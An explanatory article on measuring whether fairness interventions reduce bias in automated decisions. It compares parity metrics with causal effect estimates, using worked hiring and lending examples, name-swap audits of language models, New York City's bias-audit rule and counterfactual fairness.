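# Can fairness interventions in automated decisions be shown causally to reduce bias?

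## Two ways to check whether a fairness intervention worked

A fairness intervention is a change to an automated decision system that aims to reduce bias against a group. For example, an employer might reweight the data used to train its hiring model, a bank might lower the credit score that one group needs for a loan, or a software company might add a sentence to a language model's prompt telling it to ignore race. Engineers also call this a mitigation. The group's members share a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or ethics forbids discrimination.

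People generally check whether a mitigation worked by comparing the system's outputs across groups or by measuring a causal effect. The comparison relies on parity metrics, such as the gap between the rates at which a hiring model selects men and women. These metrics require only records, so they are easy to compute, and they have become the usual evidence. A causal effect is harder to measure because it concerns what would have happened to the same people if one thing had been different, such as their race or the mitigation itself. A study of the effect of race may not show whether the mitigation had an effect.

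### Automated decisions and where engineers change them

Legal definitions of "automated decision" cover decisions that software helps a person make, as well as those it makes alone. The definition in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) covers any computational process, statistical or machine-learned, that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion and that materially affects people. California's rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, also cover software that only helps a person decide. Data Protection Report (2025) counted this among the rules' surprises for employers.

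A judge who reads a risk score before ruling on bail is part of the system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use such scores. The paper's notation separates four things that people often confuse. X is what the institution knows about a person, R is the score that a model computes from X, D is the decision, and Y is what happens afterwards, such as whether the defendant returns to court. In the simplest systems, R alone determines D, with D = 1 whenever R exceeds a threshold t. When a judge uses the score to make the decision, D also depends on the judge.

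Engineers can intervene at nearly every step. For ordinary classifiers, *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) groups the methods by stage. Before training, engineers can alter labels or features in the data, or give some records more weight so that errors on them count more. During training, they can add a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the first model's outputs, and train the first model so that the second predicts poorly. After training, they can change the decision threshold without changing the model.

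Language models offer more places to intervene. Engineers can filter or rebalance the training text, change the training objective, rewrite the prompt, shift the probabilities of the next word, or rewrite biased output (*Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared written instructions against bias with an edit to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They recorded activations for two sets of texts that differed in the race or gender of the person described, then subtracted one set's average from the other's to get a direction associated with race or gender. When the model screened résumés, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

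### The parity metrics

Write A for the protected attribute, with values a and b, and let D = 1 mean that the system selects the person. The selection-rate gap is

P(D = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1 | A = b).

A gap of zero is called demographic parity or statistical parity. This criterion does not depend on Y, so a lender could meet it by approving careful borrowers in one group and careless ones in the other.

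Equalised odds brings the outcome in. It requires

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

In lending, where Y = 1 could stand for repayment, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups (equal true positive rates), and so must people who would default (equal false positive rates).

Calibration concerns the score. Within each group, a score of r should mean a chance of r:

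P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group.

These requirements can conflict. For a yes-or-no prediction, calibration across groups means that positive predictions are right equally often in both groups. If the groups differ in how often Y = 1, a yes-or-no prediction that produces any false positives cannot be calibrated in this sense and also have equal error rates in both groups.

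All three formulas are conditional probabilities, so they describe associations in a set of records, such as which groups received which decisions. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) points out that a model can satisfy statistical parity while the discriminatory mechanisms behind the data stay in place.

### Potential outcomes and causal diagrams

Statisticians usually define a causal effect through potential outcomes. Take one applicant. D(a₁) is the decision that would follow if the decision-maker took the applicant to belong to group a₁, and D(a₀) is the decision that would follow if the decision-maker took the same applicant to belong to group a₀. Only one of them happens, so nobody can read the effect for a single person off the record. What researchers can hope to estimate is an average over many people:

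τ = E[D(a₁)] − E[D(a₀)].

The attribute effect is the effect of an attribute, such as sex, on a decision. In *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) say a decision process has causal parity when this effect is zero. They define the effect by what the decision-maker perceives at a stated moment. An experimenter can't reassign an applicant's sex, but changing the name on a résumé can change what the recruiter believes it to be.

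Estimating τ from existing records requires assumptions, and Rahmattalabi and Xiang's hiring examples show how they can fail. One applicant's group must not affect another applicant's result, but a recruiter who has just read three outstanding applications from women may look at the fourth woman differently. Comparable people must exist in both groups. If every woman in the pool has a PhD and every man has only a master's degree, no analysis can separate the effect of sex from that of education. The recorded categories must also match the ones that matter to the employer. This assumption fails if the file lists only men and women but the employer treats nonbinary applicants differently from both.

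The remaining assumption, that there are no hidden confounders, is usually the problem. A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Liu and colleagues give the example of a defendant's demeanour in court, which no database records. It may sway the judge's decision to detain, and it may also be related to how the defendant would behave if released. A comparison of detained and released defendants would then attribute to detention differences that already existed. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), which defined group fairness in terms of potential outcomes some years earlier, assumes that no hidden confounder exists and recommends sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the answer would change if one did.

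A mediator, by contrast, lies on the route from cause to effect. Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 are the classic case. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that turned most people away. In a causal diagram, where each arrow runs from a cause to something it influences, the story has two routes:

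sex → department → admission

sex → admission

The arrow from sex to admission represents the direct effect, and the path through department represents the indirect effect. With no confounding, the two together make up the total effect. Comparing men and women within a department blocks the indirect path, so the comparison is fine for estimating the direct effect but badly misleading as an estimate of the total effect.

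The choice of moment also matters here. If interviewers mark women down and the firm then hires strictly by interview score, men and women with equal scores will have equal chances of being hired, and an analyst who holds the score fixed will find no effect of sex. Rahmattalabi and Xiang therefore ask analysts to specify the moment when the decision-maker perceives the attribute, and to treat everything after it as a possible result of that perception.

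In the notation used with causal diagrams, P(D = 1 | A = a) is the selection rate observed among people in group a. P(D = 1 | do(A = a)) is the rate that would result from setting the attribute to a and letting the rest of the system respond. A confounder makes these two rates differ.

### The attribute effect and the intervention effect

The word "intervention" now has two senses, which causes much confusion. In τ, the intervention changes the applicant's group. The intervention effect is the difference between what happens with the fairness intervention and what would have happened without it, so here the intervention changes the system.

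Economists tend to compare whole systems. In *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, Cowgill and Tucker (2019) compare outcomes under an algorithm with outcomes under the process it would replace. They distinguish this from the "counterfactual fairness" of computer scientists, which concerns whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group. The two comparisons can easily give different answers. If a hiring tool that favours men by two points replaces recruiters who favoured them by five, it reduces bias even though gender still affects its decisions.

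Liu and colleagues likewise treat the introduction of a system as a policy whose effects need evaluation, and they insist on comparing it with a realistic alternative, such as the priority rules or staff discretion an agency would use without the model. Confounders can bias this comparison too. New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment into its bail decisions in 2017, and Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention there since then. But they warn that such tools tend to arrive alongside wider reforms of prosecution, which makes it hard to tell how much of any fall the tool caused.

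The attribute effect and the intervention effect meet when a developer claims that a mitigation made decisions less biased. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) was an early attempt to join them: it measures how far an intervention weakens the link between a sensitive attribute and an outcome. In symbols, let τ₀ be the attribute effect without the mitigation and τ₁ the attribute effect with it. To claim a reduction is to claim that

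|τ₁| < |τ₀|.

To claim neutralisation is to claim that

|τ₁| < δ

for a stated margin δ, the largest effect that one is prepared to treat as negligible. Neither claim implies the other. With a margin of two points, a fall from ten points to four is a reduction without neutralisation. A rise from half a point to one point leaves the effect inside the margin although the mitigation made it worse. And a swing from three points in favour of men to three points in favour of women is a large intervention effect and no reduction whatever, which is why the bars for absolute value belong in the formula. (Showing from a finite sample that an effect lies inside a margin takes a different test from failing to detect one.)

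### An example with two jobs

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply to a firm with two kinds of job. In group A, 80 seek job 1 and 20 seek job 2, while in group B, 20 seek job 1 and 80 seek job 2. The firm's system selects 60% of those who seek job 1 and 20% of those who seek job 2, whatever their group. Assume that people who seek the same job are equally qualified, and that nothing confounds the relationship between group and selection.

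Group A gets 48 places in job 1 and 4 in job 2, so its selection rate is 52%. Group B gets 12 and 16, so its rate is 28%. The gap is 24 points, and none of it is a direct effect. The firm then adopts a mitigation that sets group A's selection rates at 45% in job 1 and 20% in job 2, and group B's at 80% and 30%.

| Selection rate | Group A | Group B | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1, before | 60% | 60% | 0 |
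| Job 2, before | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Overall, before | 52% | 28% | +24 |
| Job 1, after | 45% | 80% | −35 |
| Job 2, after | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| Overall, after | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Measured by the selection-rate gap, the mitigation is a complete success. Its intervention effect on selection is to move 12 places from group A to group B, while the firm still fills 80 places in total.

The attribute effect depends on what one holds fixed. If group membership can act through every route, including job choice, τ₀ is 24 points and τ₁ is zero, so the mitigation has removed the total effect. If the job is held fixed, the effect is zero before the mitigation, but after it the effect is 35 points in job 1 and 10 points in job 2, both in favour of group B. The total effect at the bottom of the table is zero because the direct and indirect effects cancel out.

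Whether the mitigation repairs a bias or creates a new one depends on why the two groups apply for different jobs. If the firm had advertised job 1 only where members of group A would see it, or had a reputation for treating members of group B badly in that job, the route through job choice would be the firm's own indirect discrimination, and the mitigation would be compensating for it. If people simply wanted different jobs, it would be hard to call the result anything but discrimination, because a member of group B who applies for job 1 has an 80% chance against 45% for an equally qualified member of group A. The table is the same in both cases, so more data of that kind would not settle whether the route through job choice is unfair. That is a judgement about the firm and its applicants, and splitting the total effect path by path at least makes the judgement explicit.

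### How random assignment makes a gap causal

Some of the best evidence of discrimination is a plain difference in selection rates, even though the earlier 24-point gap contained no direct effect. This evidence comes from audit studies, in which researchers send out fictitious applications and randomly assign the signal of the protected attribute, usually a name. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent some 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports both sets of figures and applies the audit design to language models.

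A name-swap test is an audit study of a model: the tester submits the same application under names that signal different groups. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. Fourteen models had to return "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The measure of bias was

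Δ = [P(yes | White name) − P(yes | Black name)] × 100.

This is the selection-rate gap again, with nothing added. What has changed is where the data come from. In a firm's own files, applicants from different groups also differ in the jobs they seek, their schooling and much else, and all of it ends up in the gap. When the researcher assigns the name, the applications under White names and those under Black names have the same content, so each set can stand in for what would have happened to the other. Formally, random assignment makes A independent of the potential outcomes D(a₁) and D(a₀), and therefore

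P(D = 1 | A = a₁) − P(D = 1 | A = a₀) = E[D(a₁)] − E[D(a₀)] = τ.

*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) makes the same point in words: with a randomised attribute, comparing the groups is enough.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, returned "yes" only for the White name in 953 pairs and only for the Black name in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024, is 2.12 percentage points. A model is easier to test this way than a human recruiter, who would probably notice receiving the same résumé under two names. A tester can run the model on each version separately and come close to observing both potential outcomes. The tester can't observe them exactly because models can vary from run to run even with their randomness setting at zero, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) caution in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

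Vohra and Ravikiran's own audit shows how a comparison can mislead when names are not balanced across applications. They tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, pairing every application with each of 40 names, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In a side experiment, they reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring applications and found a raw difference of −0.32 rating points against Black names. But the Black names in that subset were on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. When they estimated the effect of the name by comparing names on the same applications, the difference shrank to −0.01.

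A name-swap test holds the rest of the application fixed, including the job, so it measures the direct effect of the name on screening. On all 200 applications to the two-job firm, it would show no effect before the mitigation and an average advantage of 22.5 points for group B afterwards. The selection-rate gap in the firm's files would fall from 24 points to zero. The two checks would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the mitigation worked.

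Randomising names also measures only the effect of names, which is narrower than the effect of race or sex. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that a name rarely signals just one attribute, and Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their design cannot separate race from the social class that a name suggests.

Randomising the name shows how it affects a model's decisions, but not whether an intervention changed that effect. In Gao and colleagues' panel, every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear racial gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14, indistinguishable from zero, in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's conduct, pushed models past neutrality and then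 back towards it. That may well be right, but the experiment tested only the effect of the name within each model. Successive releases can also differ in size, training data and design, so comparing them cannot show that alignment training caused the change. Showing that would require running the same name-swap test on one model with and without that training.

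## The case for judging an intervention by parity metrics on its predictions

A company that wants to know whether a mitigation worked often has only a file of cases and two versions of its software. People who favour parity metrics think these are enough to tell.

Proponents also argue that selection rates avoid an assumption that causal estimates require. To estimate the effect of race from ordinary records, an analyst must assume that no hidden confounder exists, and can't verify this from those records. Two people who disagree about why women apply to different departments will still compute the same admission rates from the same file, and so will a regulator or an opposing party's expert. The calculation is simple enough to repeat every week, so a lender can spot a gap soon after it changes a threshold or its mix of applicants shifts. Selection rates are also the starting point for showing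 disparate impact in law, which occurs when a practice excludes one group much more than another, whatever the employer intended.

### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, turns this approach into a legal duty. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the arithmetic:

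impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category.

If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 52% of White applicants, the highest rate of any racial category, and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

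The method follows the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The two-job firm described earlier would have scored 0.54 before mitigation and 1.00 after. But the city's rule sets no pass mark, and employers need not act on a bad result, according to city guidance described in JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

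Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same 32. This supports the claim that outsiders can check this kind of evidence. The department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities.

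### Federal law is moving the other way

Even in a disparate impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a gap in selection rates was never enough by itself. The plaintiff has had to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer could answer that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

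Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, objecting that the guidelines allow liability for disparate effects alone. The office wants plaintiffs to meet a "robust causality requirement" by showing that the challenged practice, rather than outside factors or other practices, produced the disparity. At the two-job firm, the employer would presumably argue that job choice produced the 24-point gap.

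The EEOC has submitted for White House review a proposal to rescind its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins cites a federal agenda that projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the firm knew of no final rule when it wrote.

The underlying data are also at risk. According to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026), the EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. New York City's rule takes its categories from one of those reports, the EEO-1.

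None of this repeals Title VII, and some states are strengthening their own laws. Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026) describes an amendment to New York State's human rights law that expressly prohibits neutral practices with a discriminatory impact, regardless of intent. In Illinois, amendments in effect since January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer may therefore still need its impact ratios in state court even if federal agencies lose interest in them.

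### What a before-and-after comparison proves

Suppose a bank sets aside 10,000 past applications that neither version of its software saw in training, and runs both versions on all of them. Let f₀ be the software without the mitigation, f₁ the software with it, and M the chosen metric. The change is

ΔM = M(f₁) − M(f₀).

The change is a causal effect, and it is measured unusually well because the bank sees both potential outcomes for every application. Only the software differs between the two runs, so no confounder can explain the change.

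The bank's proof covers only its predictions on that population, measured against those labels if the metric uses outcomes. A series of annual bias audits proves less. If a vendor adds a mitigation in March and the next audit shows a better impact ratio, the applicants have probably changed too, so either change could explain the improvement. The vendor would have to run the old and new versions on the same applicants to isolate the mitigation's effect.

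Even the clean comparison leaves out a lot. If the labels record the prejudices of the people who produced them, a model can score better by reproducing those prejudices more closely. The protected attribute may still affect decisions after the gap in selection rates has closed, as it did at the two-job firm. People may follow some predictions and override others. The metric may also fail to measure the outcome that matters. For example, the compliance metric in Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department covered who saw housing ads rather than who found a home.

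### Why the metrics cannot all be satisfied

The bank also has to choose M. Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 paper on recidivism prediction shows where the conflict between the metrics comes from. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who would repay. Let PPV be the share of approved loans that borrowers repay, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates. In each group, good loans make up a fraction p × TPR of all applicants and bad loans make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of bad loans to good ones must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

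FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the bank makes no bad loans or no good ones. The following example has 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 300 | 120 |
| Would default and get a loan | 100 | 40 |
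| Share of loans repaid (PPV) | 75% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 16% |

The bank can truthfully report that its loans perform equally well in both groups and that creditworthy applicants have equal chances of approval. A critic can point to the impact ratio of 0.40 and the fact that applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan if they are in group A.

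Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. Suppose a score is calibrated within each group, so that the group's average score equals its base rate p. Suppose too that people who would repay have the same average score y in both groups, and people who would default have the same average score x. Then in each group

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which gives x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

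With two different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. The same paper shows that even approximate versions of these demands require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

The best-known dispute over the fairness of a risk score concerns COMPAS, which some US courts use. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its vendor replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true, and a court could not tell from the arithmetic which error mattered more. Choosing a metric therefore requires an argument about the harm each kind of error does and who suffers it.

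### Reading a difference between groups

Even with an agreed metric, a gap between groups does not by itself show what caused it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine the common practice of measuring a model's performance separately for each group and treating any difference as a sign of unfairness. They find that even the best possible predictor, with data that properly represent the population, is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of the causal structures they consider.

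A simple case is covariate shift, in which the groups have different characteristics X but the relationship between X and the outcome Y is the same for everyone. Suppose every credit file is either clear or murky, and people with clear files repay 90% of the time and people with murky files 40% of the time, whatever their group. The best yes-or-no prediction is "repay" for clear files, which is right 90% of the time, and "default" for murky ones, which is right 60% of the time. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B have clear files, accuracy is 84% in group A and 66% in group B, an 18-point gap, even though the model treats identical files the same way.

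A mitigation that changes only the model cannot raise group B's accuracy, because no model can do better with those files. It can close the gap only by making worse predictions for group A, which is known as levelling down. A before-and-after comparison of the accuracy gap would make this look like a complete success.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking such a gap by reweighting. For each group a, the analyst picks a control variable V and weights the whole population so that V has the same distribution as in group a. The statistic is

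T_a = (performance in group a) − (performance in the reweighted population).

In the credit example, with V as the type of file, reweighting the population to group B's mix of files gives an accuracy of 66%, so T is zero and the difference in file types accounts for the gap. Choosing V is difficult. Controlling for X works under covariate shift. Controlling for Y works under label shift, but only if the model does not use group membership. Under label shift, the groups differ in how often Y = 1, but people with the same outcome have similar characteristics. In other structures, controlling for X or Y alone is not enough.

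When they tried this on US census data, X explained more of the racial differences in performance for a model predicting income than for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance. They also note that under covariate shift, a badly fitted model that ignores group membership can pass the check as easily as a good one. If the data come from a biased selection of people, both the plain comparison and the controlled one may mislead unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about the selection, so interpreting parity metrics requires causal assumptions even though computing them does not.

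For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about how they handle fairness. One had used Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit, to compute demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration by group. Others had no fairness metrics or relied on general measures of performance, and one thought that a model for a Covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Another submitted the same query to a chatbot in Christian and Muslim versions, which is close to a name-swap test. Twenty-six interviews can't establish how common each practice is, but they support a practical argument for parity metrics, since a properly computed selection-rate gap would be a large improvement for some teams.

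### Small groups, lucky runs and convenient metrics

Parity metrics can also be unreliable measures of parity when a group is small. The second worked example in New York City's rule has a tool score 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and three of them score above the median, which gives them a rate of 75%, tied for the highest, and an impact ratio of 1.00. Their ratio would have been 0.67 if one of the three had scored just below the median. If all four had scored above it, their rate of 100% would have become the benchmark, and the ratio for White men would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.35 with no change in how the tool scored White men. With three successes in four, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

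The rule lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, but this exemption does not cover a category of four people in 168, which is 2.4%. Employers must publish the number of applicants in each category, so readers can see when a category is small, but they do not have to publish a margin of error.

Training adds another source of noise, because many models start from random numbers and see their training data in random order, so two runs of the same training procedure can produce different gaps. Qian and colleagues tested 22 mitigation techniques in 2021 and found that fairness measures varied by up to 12.6% between runs with the same settings and the same random seed. The held-out comparison still proves that replacing one trained model with another changed the metric, but not that the mitigation would do the same the next time someone trains the model. To show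 that, engineers need to train several copies with the mitigation and several without it, and check whether the difference between the two sets is large compared with the spread within each.

The analyst's freedom to choose a metric is harder for outsiders to see. Five metrics computed for four protected attributes give 20 comparisons. If a mitigation does nothing, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure will usually be lower, but a team that picks its metric after seeing the results can still report noise as a success. Metrics also conflict when base rates differ, so the team may find a favorable one even without random variation.

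Defenders of parity metrics can fairly say that these faults have ordinary statistical remedies that don't require a causal diagram. Analysts can report intervals, repeat the training, and name the metric and the groups before they see the results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their audit of language models. New York City's rule also sets the formula in advance, though an employer with enough records of its own can still choose whether the audit uses those records or data pooled from several employers.

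## The case for measuring the causal effect of the protected attribute

People who favour causal measures define bias as the effect of a protected attribute on a decision through unfair routes, so they think a mitigation works only if it reduces that effect. By that standard, the two-job firm described earlier measured the wrong thing when it compared selection rates. A larger sample would only have confirmed that its mitigation had closed the gap in those rates.

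Someone therefore has to decide which causal routes are unfair. In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) imagine job applicants whose political beliefs influence where they live and how much community service they do. If the employer considers address and community service, political belief affects hiring through both. The employer can defend considering community service, because it is evidence of suitability for the job, but can hardly defend rejecting people for their address. Binkyte and colleagues call community service an explaining variable and address a proxy.

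*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), by Plečko and Bareinboim, connects this choice to discrimination law. They read disparate treatment doctrine as forbidding, at a minimum, any direct effect of the attribute. Disparate impact doctrine, at its most demanding, would forbid indirect effects too. In practice, an employer can plead business necessity, and this defence determines which indirect effects remain lawful.

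### Structural causal models

To isolate the effect along one causal path, an analyst needs a model of how the variables affect one another. A structural causal model contains observed variables, background variables that are not caused by the observed ones, and an equation for each observed variable that computes it from its causes. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

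Plečko and Bareinboim's model of the Berkeley admissions has three equations. Let A = 1 for men, W = 1 for applicants to a science department, and D = 1 for admission:

A = 1 with probability 0.5

W = 1 with probability 0.5 + λA

D = 1 with probability 0.1 + αA + βW

The gap in admission rates between men and women is then α + λβ. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 points, which matches the widely used data on Berkeley's six largest departments. (The gap for the whole university was nine points.) In this case, the university ignores sex, and women apply less often to the departments that admit more people. The gap would also be 14 points if α = 0.14 and λ = 0, but then men and women would choose the same departments and the university would discriminate directly. Analysts cannot distinguish these cases using the overall gap, however many applicants there are. They can do so by comparing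 men and women within departments, but only if the diagram is right, and they rarely know the right diagram.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used these models to define fairness for one person at a time. A predictor is counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group:

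A decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute would not change the probability of any outcome. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, and D(a) the decision that would be made if A were set to a. The condition is then P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a), for every decision d and every alternative value a′.

D stands here for a prediction or a decision, and X for what the institution knows about the person.

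Computing the counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose an applicant's score on a law school's test is 60 + 10A + U, where A = 1 for the advantaged group and U is everything else that affects the score. An applicant with A = 0 scores 65.

1. Abduction infers the background variable from the evidence: U = 65 − 60 = 5.
2. Action replaces the equation for A with A = 1.
3. Prediction runs the altered model with the inferred U, which gives a score of 75.

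If the school admits everyone who scores above 70, it rejects this applicant but would have admitted the same person had they belonged to the advantaged group. A rule that admits everyone with U above 3 would be counterfactually fair. But the school can't compute U without knowing the applicant's group, so deleting the protected attribute may make a rule less fair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, using both race and colour isolates aggressiveness and removes the overcharge.

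They insist on an individual definition because a system that strongly favoured half of a group and strongly disfavoured the other half could have an average effect of zero.

The main test in "Counterfactual Fairness" used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. A model that predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance test scores, race and sex had a root mean squared error, a measure of typical prediction error, of 0.873. One fair version used an inferred "knowledge" variable and had an error of 0.929. Another used what remained of the grades and test scores after subtracting the average effects of race and sex, and had an error of 0.918. The fair versions' errors were therefore about 5–6% higher than the full model's.

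Kusner and colleagues also generated counterfactual students to test the ordinary models. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions, even in the model that was not given race or sex. Changing sex had little effect on the predictions because sex had little effect on earlier grades or test scores. This test assumes that the "knowledge" model is true. Kusner and colleagues admit that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable, and they describe the untestable parts of a model as conjectures. This is a major limitation for a method meant to certify decisions about individuals, even if one accepts that race can be a cause.

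Counterfactual fairness also raises a moral difficulty, which Ricardo Silva, one of the paper's four authors, discusses at length in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He imagines a business owner who faces ethnic prejudice from the local community. A counterfactually fair score would not hold the owner's ethnicity against the loan application, but the prejudice might still cause the business to fail and leave the owner in debt. Silva argues that institutions should share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for lenders. This seems reasonable, but a bank can't arrange it by changing its model.

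### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness is more or less equivalent to equal selection rates. If they are right, developers could skip the causal model.

One half of their argument is sound under a stated condition. Suppose a system is counterfactually fair and nothing confounds the relationship between group and decision. Then

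P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | A = a′) = P(D = 1 | A = a′).

The first step averages the definition over everyone in group a. The middle step assumes no confounding, and the last holds because D(a′) is the actual decision for people in group a′. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the Berkeley example under the same assumption. With confounding, the result can fail. If a lender decides by age alone, and one racial group happens to be older without race causing anyone's age, the lender is counterfactually fair but its approval rates differ between groups.

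The other half is the claim that a system with equal selection rates can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification. The two-job firm shows why this is wrong as a claim about the world. After the mitigation, both groups have a selection rate of 40%. But a member of group A who seeks job 2 has a 20% chance of being selected, while everyone in group B has at least a 30% chance. This person would have had a higher chance as a member of group B, whichever job they would then have sought.

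Rosenblatt and Witter avoid such cases by choosing the causal model themselves. They treat the system's own prediction as the background variable. Demographic parity makes the prediction independent of group, as they think a background variable should be, and a predictor that repeats this variable cannot change when the group does. For the firm, this means assuming that everyone it selected would also have been selected as a member of the other group. Silva correctly objects that they have confused a mathematical construct with a real cause.

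Silva's counterexample is a test score that is normally distributed in each group. The analyst subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives both groups the same distribution, so demographic parity holds. Rosenblatt and Witter recommend a very similar rescaling. Whether the result is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's score in one group and the score the same person would have had in the other. If ρ = 1, everyone would have the same standardised score in either group, so the rule is fair. If ρ = 0.5, someone two standard deviations above the mean in one group would, on average, have been only one above the mean in the other. No experiment can reveal ρ, because we never observe the same person's score in both groups.

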